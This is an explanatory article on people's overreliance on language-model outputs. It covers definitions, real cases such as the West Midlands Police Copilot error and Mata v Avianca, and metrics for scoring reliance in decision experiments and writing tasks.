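# Overreliance on language-model outputs: causes, measurement and remedies in user studies

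## What counts as overreliance

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, is a program that writes text in reply to a request. People who use one often accept its wrong answers. Researchers call this overreliance, and they study it mainly by giving people answers the researchers already know to be right or wrong and recording what people do with them.

The same thing has happened outside the laboratory, in English policing. In September 2025 West Midlands Police were preparing for a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom, and the search returned a match against West Ham United. The chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke (2026), wrote in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*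 that "there was no such fixture". Craig Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, told a parliamentary committee by letter that the manager had emailed the result to one of the operation's commanders, who noted it in the operational plan, and had then repeated it at a meeting of senior officers on 17 September. In October the match appeared in a written report to the safety advisory group, the local body that advises on large public events.

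The group had advised Aston Villa to give visiting fans no tickets on 16 October, before it received that report, so the invented match does not by itself explain the ban. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct was still investigating an allegation that a staff member took wrong information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

In this field, reliance means acting on an AI system's output. Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong, or delegating to the system when that is undesirable. The intelligence manager's use of the Copilot result fits the definition. The commander's case is less clear, because the commander relied on a colleague's email and the standard definitions cover only the person who uses the AI. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, revised May 2026)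 gives a clearer example of a programmer who accepts generated code that contains a security hole, despite having the expertise to act differently.

The opposite failure is underreliance, which means rejecting or ignoring a correct output that would have helped. It gets less attention, though *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that it can do as much harm. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and one's own judgment when the AI is wrong. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis that Microsoft issued in 2024, set out the possibilities in a grid much like this one:

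| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

If someone accepts everything from a system that is right 95 times in 100, 95 of those 100 decisions will fall in a good cell of the grid without the person having judged any of the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, therefore favours a stricter definition, in which appropriate reliance requires the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Accepting everything does not meet this definition, even when the results are good.

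Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld objected in 2023 to defining overreliance by outcome, and Passi and colleagues take up the objection. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI, which this time is wrong. This is overreliance under an "outcome-graded" definition but appropriate reliance under a "strategy-graded" one, which is based on what the person could reasonably expect beforehand. The strategy-graded definition seems to judge the person more sensibly. Most experiments nevertheless grade outcomes, which are far easier to count, so their results show how often people accept errors but not whether accepting them was reasonable.

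### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, usually following Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*. The review treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Reliance is behavior, so an observer can record it. Trust also tends to apply to a system as a whole, while reliance happens case by case, so a person can think well of Copilot in general and still reject a particular answer.

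Trust and reliance are connected, but only loosely. People seldom understand a complex system fully, and Lee and See argue that trust then guides how far they rely on it. But Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues note that time pressure and workload can produce reliance without much trust, and so can curiosity about what the system can do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that people can over-rely on a system without trusting it too much, either through user error or because they want to avoid responsibility for a decision.

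Reliance does not rise and fall in direct proportion to trust, so making people more suspicious won't necessarily fix overreliance. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions, cites earlier evidence that lower trust may lead people to avoid a system altogether, which would replace overreliance with underreliance. Researchers therefore can't conclude from a fall in trust on a questionnaire that people have become better at spotting wrong answers. They have to look at which answers people accept and reject.

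### From automation to language models

The vocabulary for overreliance is older than chatbots. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how operators use automated equipment and classified the failures. They used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation, which can lead operators to stop monitoring it properly or bias their decisions. They used "disuse" to mean neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 US Army report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, treats both failures as common among human operators.

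Psychologists explain overreliance and underreliance with two different tendencies. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contrary information. Algorithm aversion, a term Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced in 2015, is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when using it would be the better choice. Both can occur in the same person, who might follow a system closely until its first visible error and then abandon it.

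Ibrahim and colleagues report that studies of reliance on AI multiplied around 2020. The AI in those studies was typically a classifier, a program that assigns each case one label from a fixed list. Its advice was short and either right or wrong, so researchers could easily define what counted as accepting it. They took their experimental method from earlier work on how people use each other's advice, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it.

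This method works less well for language models. One reply may contain several claims, only some of them true, and the user may ask follow-up questions that change the answer. A draft essay or a long conversation has no single point of acceptance that researchers can count. Early experiments on language models mostly avoided the problem by having participants judge whether a factual statement was true or false. This made them comparable with the classifier studies but left out much of what people use chatbots for.

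### The basic experiment

In a typical study, participants see an AI's answer to a question with a known answer, then give their own final answer. The AI's answers are correct on some questions and wrong on others. The wrong answers may be the system's own mistakes or errors that the researchers planted. The researchers count a case of overreliance when a participant's final answer matches a wrong AI answer.

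In the one-stage form, the participant sees the question and the AI's answer together and responds once. In the two-stage form, also called the judge-advisor design, the participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, then answers again. Raees and Papangelis found the two-stage form in 20 of their 22 experiments and the one-stage form in four; some used both.

Many studies record people's answers both before and after they see the AI's advice, because the first answer helps separate people whom the advice misled from people who were already wrong. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question, the AI's answer is wrong, and 60 people give the wrong answer. In a one-stage study, which records only final answers, all 60 count as cases of overreliance. If a two-stage study shows that 40 of them had the wrong answer before they saw any advice, then the AI changed the minds of only 20. Researchers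 can estimate this difference in a one-stage study by adding a comparison group that works without AI, but they still can't identify which individuals the advice moved. With two-stage data, they can identify those individuals and calculate several scores from the pairs of answers, such as the share of people who switch.

The two-stage form is less realistic because writing down an answer first makes people think about the question and may make them reluctant to change their minds. Chatbot users often haven't thought about the question or settled on an answer before they ask. The intelligence manager in Birmingham was looking up a fact, presumably with no first answer to defend, and could have checked Copilot's reply against a fixture list instead of accepting it. The one-stage form better matches that kind of lookup.

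Neither form shows why a person accepted an answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that scores based on final answers cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance. Someone who weighed the advice carefully and was fooled gets the same score as someone who never read it. Records of real conversations show some of how people use the advice, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that a chat log captures the user's next message and little of the user's beliefs or later decisions. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, so there is also much less evidence about people who know their subject.

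### A single error and lasting dependence

Overreliance happens in a particular instance. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish it from overdependence, a lasting pattern in which a person hands over to AI the thinking and learning they could do themselves. Either can occur without the other. A first-time user can accept a false answer, and a daily user who checks every line can still lose the habit of working without help.

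*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (2026) describes a case close to that of the daily user. The software engineers in its sample generally checked the code they got from language models, but they had also come to consult those models before any other source of information. The study treats this habit as a form of overreliance, though under the definitions above it is closer to dependence, since the engineers were not accepting wrong answers. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which behavior was measured, because "overreliance" may refer to habitual use or to accepting wrong answers.

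Ibrahim and colleagues worry about both dependence and overreliance. They concede that losing speed at mental arithmetic to a calculator does little harm, because the calculator is highly reliable and the skill is narrow. But they are concerned that dependence on language models could weaken broader skills, including the critical reasoning people need to notice the model's mistakes. More dependence could then produce more overreliance. An hour-long experiment cannot test for this possible feedback loop.

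### Where the definitions agree

Definitions of overreliance differ across disciplines, but Ibrahim and colleagues find that they share three features. Under these definitions, overreliance is typically unintentional, arises from a mismatch between what the user expects of the system and what it can do, and produces measurable failures of judgment or oversight.

The American lawsuit *Mata v Avianca* fits all of them rather well. Lawyers for the plaintiff filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had searched for some of the cases and failed to find them, but carried on, believing that ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own", as quoted by the law firm Proskauer. The failure was easy to establish because the decisions did not exist. In a sanctions order of June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel described the time and money the opposing side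 had lost. He also recorded that the lawyers' own defence counsel had briefly listed three of the fake cases as authorities before noticing the mistake.

Other cases fit the definition less well. A tired employee who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes, but skips the check to get home, has accurate expectations and knowingly risks an error without intending one. The same is true of someone who skips the check because they want to be able to blame the software. The requirement of a measurable failure is also hard to apply when people ask language models about careers and relationships, where no answer key exists. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge this, and think overreliance in those areas may matter more because it is harder to detect.

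### Counting reported incidents

They also tried to estimate how often overreliance figures in reported harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused or nearly caused damage. They had three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) classify 1,339 incidents, based on title and description, by whether people had relied on an AI system without adequate checking or supervision. The instructions excluded deepfake scams and cases in which a system merely malfunctioned. Only the 147 incidents (11%) that all three models classified as overreliance were counted. The yearly number rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and overreliance accounted for a sustained share of all reported incidents.

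The count covers all kinds of AI, not only language models, and the labels are rough. One of the researchers hand-coded 100 incidents without seeing the models' votes and agreed with the models' labels on 78. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.53, a moderate level. The published check also has a discrepancy. The text describes a sample of 50 incidents that the models had flagged and 50 that they had not, but the results table gives the flagged share as 37%, and the table's other scores are consistent with 37% and inconsistent with 50%.

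If the table is right, the researcher confirmed 26 of the 37 flagged incidents and found overreliance in 11 of the 63 others. The same error rates across the whole database would give about 310 cases, roughly twice the published figure. The check is too small and unclear to support that number either, and Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the labels only to describe broad trends. Even with more careful labelling, the count would include only incidents that reach the database, which excludes wrong answers that nobody notices.

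## How reliance is scored when answers are right or wrong

When a question has a known answer, researchers can count overreliance directly instead of inferring it from incident reports. They still have to choose which trials to count and what total to divide by, and published formulas that differ in these choices can give overreliance rates of 78%, 60% or 24% for the same set of answers.

In an invented example, a participant answers 100 multiple-choice questions in a two-stage experiment. The participant's first answers are right on 40 questions, and the AI's answers are right on 50.

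| First answer | AI advice | Trials | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches to the advice on 21, stays wrong on 9 |
| Right | Right | 20 | Stays right on all 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | Ends wrong on 27, ends right on 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Switches to the advice on 12, stays right on 8 |

We assume for now that when the person and the AI are both wrong, they have picked the same wrong option, and that the person keeps it on the 27 trials that end with a wrong answer.

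### Accuracy, agreement and switching

The simplest score is final accuracy:

final accuracy = correct final answers / all final answers

Accuracy after the advice is (21 + 20 + 3 + 8) / 100, or 52%, up from 40% before it. Someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would have reached 70%, because at least one of the two was right on 70 questions. The person therefore gained 12 points out of a possible 30. Accuracy alone does not show that the advice corrected 21 answers and spoiled 12.

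Two other common scores measure how closely people follow the AI:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's / all final answers

switch fraction = changes to the AI's answer / trials on which the first answer differed from the AI's

The agreement fraction is 80/100, or 0.80. This can overstate reliance, because on 47 of those 80 trials the person had already chosen the AI's answer before seeing it. The switch fraction counts only the 50 questions on which the person and the AI disagreed at first. The person switched to the AI's answer on 33 of them, which gives 0.66. Neither formula uses the answer key, so neither can separate overreliance from sensible use of good advice.

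A multiple-choice answer either changes or stays the same, but a numerical estimate can move part of the way. For estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) used the weight of advice in an experiment with 400 recruits. It found that three interventions could reduce overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Participants estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and estimated again. A high weight of advice is not overreliance in itself, because the ideal weight depends on the correct answer. One jar held 403 chickpeas. If someone first guessed 300, saw advice of 500 and settled on 400, the weight would be 100/200, or 0.5, which is almost ideal. Adopting the advice fully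 would have scored 1 and left the person 97 chickpeas out.

The measure also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the formula then divides by a small number. One participant changed an estimate from 600 to 4,480 after receiving advice of 544, which gave a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues dropped weights above 5 or below −5.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

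Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of scores that do use the answer key. They count only trials on which either the person or the AI is right at first, but not both:

RAIR (relative AI reliance) = switches from a wrong answer to correct advice / trials with a wrong first answer and correct advice

RSR (relative self-reliance) = correct answers kept despite wrong advice / trials with a correct first answer and wrong advice

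In the example, RAIR is 21/30, or 0.70, and RSR is 8/20, or 0.40. Subtracting each score from 1 gives the matching error rate. This person rejects correct advice on 30% of the trials where it would have helped, and gives up a correct answer on 60% of the trials where the advice is wrong. A perfect score on each measure is 1, but Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach it, because some AI errors are random and a person has no way to notice them.

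Schemmer and colleagues dropped the trials on which the person and the AI agree from the start, because if the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgment. If both are wrong at first and the person ends up right, the researchers regard that as collaboration more than reliance. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), a later study that also used hotel reviews, reproduces both formulas.

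Schemmer and colleagues count a pair of scores as appropriate reliance if the person with AI advice is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. The person in the example passes, with 52% accuracy against 40% alone and 50% for the AI. But that 52% includes three questions that the person got right when both first answers were wrong, which RAIR and RSR ignore. Without those three, accuracy would be 49% and the person would fail. A person can also pass despite a lot of overreliance, as this one did after giving up a correct answer on 12 of 20 occasions.

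The two scores need to be read together. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was right half the time. Those who saw advice without an explanation had an average RAIR of about 0.30 and an average RSR of about 0.72, so they switched to correct advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time. These nearly equal rates suggest that they kept their correct answers mainly because they seldom switched at all, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

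### Three views of the same eight outcomes

A person's first answer, the advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis identify three views on how to classify them. The traditional view uses only the advice and the final answer. The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues. Federico Cabitza and colleagues introduced the dominance view in 2023, which classifies outcomes by whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. The table follows the one in the review, with a column added for the worked example.

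| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | Trials in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 27 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 9 |
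| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 20 |

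In the example, the AI was wrong on 50 trials, and the person's final answer was also wrong on 39 of them. On the traditional view, overreliance is therefore 39/50, or 78%. The appropriateness view includes only the 20 trials on which the person's initial answer was correct. The person abandoned that answer on 12 of them, so overreliance is 12/20, or 60%. On the other 27 of the 39 trials counted by the traditional view, the person was already wrong before seeing the AI's advice.

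A hospital that wants to know how many of its AI's errors reach patients needs something like the traditional rate, because a patient is no better off if the doctor would have made the same mistake alone. A researcher who wants to know how often the advice misled people needs the appropriateness rate. That rate may still miss some harm because it excludes trials in which the person's initial answer was already wrong. In those trials, wrong advice could reassure someone who was about to reconsider.

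The traditional view can also misclassify responses to multiple-choice questions because it records answers only as right or wrong. If the AI wrongly recommends option B and the person wrongly insists on option D, the trial still counts as overreliance, even though the person rejected the advice.

The 24% figure comes from a formula for overreliance in an appendix to the same review. The formula divides the number of correct answers that the person changed to wrong ones (12) by the number of trials on which the person and the AI initially disagreed (50). The AI's advice was correct on 30 of those trials, so following it could not have been overreliance. Including these 30 trials makes the rate look low, and the rate would fall further if the AI improved, even if the person responded to wrong advice exactly as before.

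The dominance view calls changing a wrong answer to the AI's correct one "beneficial over-reliance", which would be a contradiction under the usual definition of over-reliance. But the view names all eight outcomes and makes the effect of switching easy to see, with 21 changes for the better and 12 for the worse.

### What 22 studies measured

Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that took the traditional view, ten that took the appropriateness view and two that took the dominance view. The most common measure was final accuracy, which 16 studies used. Thirteen reported an overreliance rate, but only eight reported an underreliance rate. Ten used RAIR, nine used RSR, eight used the agreement fraction and eight used the switch fraction. Five reported accuracy on the trials with an initial disagreement, which would be 29/50, or 58%, in the worked example.

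These counts cover only part of the field. Raees and Papangelis started with 729 search results from 2018 onwards and excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so researchers probably use those simpler measures more often than the review suggests.

The studies had about 309 participants on average, with a standard deviation of 274. Most recruited crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, and about 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Half the studies acknowledged limitations of this kind. Seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one. The tasks included classifying leaves, judging loan applications and predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed set of answers, and Raees and Papangelis think generative AI may need different measures.

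Scores are hard to compare across studies because the measures and tasks vary. An RSR of 0.7 on easy questions, where people have good reason to be sure of their first answer, does not mean the same as 0.7 on questions where they were mostly guessing. Raees and Papangelis recommend a standard set of measures, but this would not remove differences in the tasks.

### Combining the scores into a ratio

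A single number is convenient for comparing groups, and Bo and colleagues combine the two scores into one:

appropriate reliance ratio = RAIR / (1 − RSR)

The ratio divides the rate at which people follow correct advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means they follow both equally often, so their choices do not depend on whether the advice is right. In the example, the ratio is 0.70/0.60, or about 1.17, which is only slightly better than 1.

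Bo and colleagues apply this formula to more trials than Schemmer and colleagues would. One of their tasks used reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each question had five options, so a person and an AI could choose different wrong answers. Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong answer to another as overreliance, reasoning that the person gained nothing by following the advice and would have learned more by continuing to think. They count keeping the original wrong answer as correct self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave out both cases, which could not arise in their own experiment because it had only two options.

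The difference can change the result. Suppose the person's answer differed from the AI's on 10 of the 30 trials in the example where both were wrong, and the person switched to the AI's answer on 8 of those 10. RSR is still 8/20, or 0.40, under the rules of Schemmer and colleagues. Under the rules of Bo and colleagues, it becomes 10/30, or 0.33, and the ratio falls from 1.17 to 1.05. Counting wrong-to-wrong switches seems reasonable, since the person did act on a wrong output, but the two versions of RSR should not be presented as the same measure.

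A more serious weakness is that the ratio can look good when someone hardly uses the AI. A second person with the same first answers and the same advice might switch to correct advice on only 3 of 30 trials and to wrong advice on 1 of 20. Their RAIR is 0.10 and their 1 − RSR is 0.05, so their ratio is 2.0, compared with 1.17 for the first person. Yet if everything else stays the same, the second person's final accuracy is 45%, compared with 52% for the first person and 50% for the AI alone. The ratio is also unstable at such low rates, because one more switch to wrong advice would halve it to 1.0, and with no such switches it would be undefined.

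Bo and colleagues' results for the jar task show a similar pattern. To calculate the ratio, they had to decide how far an estimate must move to count as reliance, and they tried three thresholds. For the group that received ordinary advice, the ratio was 1.07 when almost any movement toward the advice counted, 1.32 when the estimate had to move more than halfway, and 1.45 when it had to move nearly all the way. RAIR fell from 0.91 to 0.47 over the same range. The ratio rose as fewer answers met the definition of reliance, even though the answers themselves were the same at every threshold.

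A larger body of data shows that a better ratio can go with worse decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People adopted correct advice that contradicted their own judgment only 34% of the time. When wrong advice contradicted a correct judgment, they kept their own answer 80% of the time and switched the other 20%, which gives a ratio of 0.34/0.20, or 1.7.

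Berger and colleagues compared this with a simulated procedure in which the person and the AI answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's advice. The tiebreakers sided with the AI on 71% of disagreements when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a ratio of only about 1.3. The procedure was still more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The AI was right 77% of the time and in most of the disagreements, so siding with it more often raised accuracy despite the extra errors. Berger and colleagues conclude that people who receive advice cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice well enough and also use too little of it.

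### Relying too much and choosing badly

People can follow wrong advice and override correct advice in almost any combination. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out the possibilities for yes-or-no questions. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows it 70% of the time. If the person follows exactly the correct recommendations, final accuracy is 100%. If every recommendation the person overrides is correct, it is 40%. If the person chooses at random which recommendations to follow, expected accuracy is (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3), or 58%. People who rely on the AI very differently can also reach the same accuracy. With the same AI, a person can reach 60% by following 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct, or by following 90% and overriding only correct ones.

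A remedy can raise an overall score for appropriate reliance without helping people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If the AI is right more often than not, people can raise the score just by following its advice more often, whether or not it is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to the AI's advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. The paper cautions against taking the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

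Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose measuring the two problems separately. They begin with a contradiction in the usual definitions. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A person accepts 9 of its 10 wrong answers and rejects 5 of its 90 correct ones, so their accuracy is 86%. Most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as overreliance under the usual definition. Yet they would have reached 90% by accepting every answer, which suggests that they relied on the AI too little.

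Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by treating reliance as a rate. They imagine a decision-maker choosing between two recommendations, the person's own first answer and the AI's. The reliance level is the share of disagreements on which the decision-maker chooses the AI's answer, which is the same as the switch fraction. Overreliance is a reliance level higher than that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information. This makes Fok and Weld's "strategy-graded" definition precise.

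The framework compares four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always following the person's first answer. In the worked example it is 50%.
- The benchmark is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who studies each question and both answers and picks the better bet every time. In the example it is 70%, if the questions contain enough clues to settle every disagreement.
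- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get if forced to follow the AI as often as the real person did.
- The actual score is the person's final accuracy, here 52%.

Two losses follow from these:

reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

The ideal decision-maker in the example would follow the AI on the 30 of 50 disagreements where it is right, and would score 70%. The real person followed it on 33 and scored 52%. An ideal decision-maker forced to accept 33 recommendations would take all 30 correct ones and 3 wrong ones, and would score 67%. The person therefore lost 3 points (70 − 67) by following the AI too often and 15 points (67 − 52) by misjudging which recommendations to accept. Dividing these by the 20-point gap between baseline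 and benchmark gives a reliance loss of 0.15 and a discrimination loss of 0.75. The second loss would have been 18 points if the person had not found, on three questions, a correct answer that neither recommendation contained.

These figures show what might help more clearly than the 60% overreliance rate does. Persuading this person to follow the AI slightly less often would recover at most 3 points. Most of the possible improvement would come from helping them recognise which advice is wrong.

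This diagnosis depends on the benchmark, however, and the benchmark depends on how well a person could tell from the questions who is right. If the questions gave no clues, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on every disagreement, since it is right on 30 of the 50. The real person's rate of 66% would then be too low, and the same behavior would count as underreliance instead of overreliance. Researchers seldom know how informative their questions are, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by assuming that each case in the data is fully knowable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

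Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. The first, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in 2021, tested whether explanations helped people answer LSAT questions with an AI. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had failed to help because they led to overreliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from people's difficulty distinguishing when to follow the AI from when not to.

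The second was Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by adding their answers to the AI's. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone, whatever kind of explanation the participants received.

In the third study, from 2021, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's prediction immediately. Those who answered first came closer to the right overall rate of reliance but had slightly higher discrimination loss. This supports the concern that a two-stage design itself changes how people use advice.

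Guo and colleagues acknowledge limits to their framework. Discrimination loss does not show whether someone misjudged the AI's chances of being right or their own chances. They also expect that, in practice, a remedy for one kind of loss will usually affect the other. The decision-maker in their model has to take one recommendation or the other, so the model does not cover estimates that move partway toward the advice.

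## Measuring reliance in writing and conversation

RAIR, RSR and the other scores above need one piece of advice and one final answer, but conversations seldom fit that form. Someone who asks a language model for a travel plan may keep the hotel, reject the restaurant, ask for a cheaper flight and then rewrite the result.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a person can rely on a model's reply for a word, a sentence or a whole line of thought. A person can also accept the model's argument but not its recommendation, or the reverse, and an accept-or-reject score cannot record either case.

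An experiment with partly wrong replies shows that a single verdict on a whole reply can leave out a lot. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each participant saw three replies, each with one paragraph for each of three choices. In two of the replies, one paragraph broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the person needed it within one. Participants marked the paragraphs they wanted changed or said they would use the reply as it was.

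Half the participants received their replies without first answering any questions from the assistant. They accepted 39% of the faulty replies unchanged, but left the faulty paragraph unmarked in 57%. The 57% includes the 18% of faulty replies in which they asked for a change only to another part. Scoring each reply as a whole would have counted those cases as rejections.

People also marked paragraphs to request changes that suited their tastes, so a mark does not prove that someone caught the error. Zheng and colleagues therefore read the written requests and found that this group had named the planted error in 38% of faulty replies. They chose not to label acceptance as overreliance or requests for changes as underreliance.

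### Edit distance, similarity and outcomes

Ibrahim and colleagues propose several measures of reliance in writing and conversation. One is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a number between 0 (identical) and 1 (nothing in common). They suggest using it to compare a user's draft with the final text. It can also be used to compare the model's text with the final text.

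Edit distance can understate how much a user relied on a model's claims. Suppose a model writes, "The museum opens at nine and admission is free on Sundays," but the museum opens at ten. One user changes only "nine" to "ten," so the edit distance is 1/11, or 0.09. Another user writes, "Sunday entry costs nothing, and doors open at nine." That takes ten word changes, for a distance of 10/11, or 0.91. By this measure, the second user hardly relied on the model, even though only that user repeated its mistake.

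Comparing the meanings of the texts would detect the second user's borrowing. Researchers convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend computing similarity for both sentences and paragraphs, since people may borrow at either level. But changing "nine" to "ten" barely alters the sentence's overall meaning, so the first user's text would also score as highly similar. With either measure, researchers still need to check which errors remain in the user's text.

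One proposal for conversations is to score the model's influence at each turn, which could show whether an early suggestion anchors later decisions. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) does something similar for opinions by tracking the gap between a person's position and the model's during a conversation.

Consecutive turns in a conversation are not independent. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a user's next message depends on the earlier replies, so an early experience can shape the rest of the conversation. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) warns that treating turns as independent overstates the sample size. Fifty conversations of 20 turns each contain 1,000 turns but may carry far less information than 1,000 independent observations.

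The last proposal is to judge reliance by whether the person achieved their goal, instead of judging the model's output. Relying on the model and succeeding would count as appropriate reliance, and relying on it and failing as overreliance. Underreliance would mean failing without the model when relying on it was the only way to succeed. For advice about a job or a relationship, researchers might have to wait days or weeks to learn the outcome.

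Judging reliance by what happens after a person follows a model's advice extends measurement to questions without an answer key, but it worsens the problem with outcome-graded definitions. A person who follows sound career advice and then loses the job in a recession would count as overreliant, as would someone who would have failed with or without the model.

### Similarity to a suggestion

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tested four similarity measures with 47 crowd workers, who read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years" and did two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. In the analytical task they judged a character's decision, and the suggestion was a complete answer. In the creative task they rewrote the ending from another character's point of view, and the suggestion was an outline.

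Two people who write about the same story will use some of the same words even if neither has read the other's text. Welzel and Vincent therefore also compared the suggestion with the texts of unassisted writers, who had never seen it. The additional overlap in the assisted texts estimates the suggestion's influence.

| Similarity measure | What it compares | Suggestion not shown | Suggestion shown | p-value |
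|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Distinct words in both texts, as a share of distinct words in either | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Structural | Dictionary forms of words, labelled by part of speech | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Semantic | Meaning, by embeddings | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Sentiment | Positive, negative or neutral treatment of the same aspects | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

People who had a suggestion scored 0.676 on semantic similarity, but people who had none scored 0.642, so the first score would overstate borrowing if read without this baseline. The effects are small, and only the one for sentiment would remain significant after a simple correction for running four tests. Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory.

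The increases came mainly from the analytical task. In the creative task, only sentiment similarity rose significantly. Because the creative task came with an outline and the analytical task with a full answer, the design cannot show whether outlines influence people less or the tasks themselves made the difference. More participants reported using the outline than the full answer. Of the 37 who said they had used the suggestion, 22 had received the outline and 15 the full answer. An outline offers ideas and an order for them but few sentences to borrow, so these measures may miss the help it gave.

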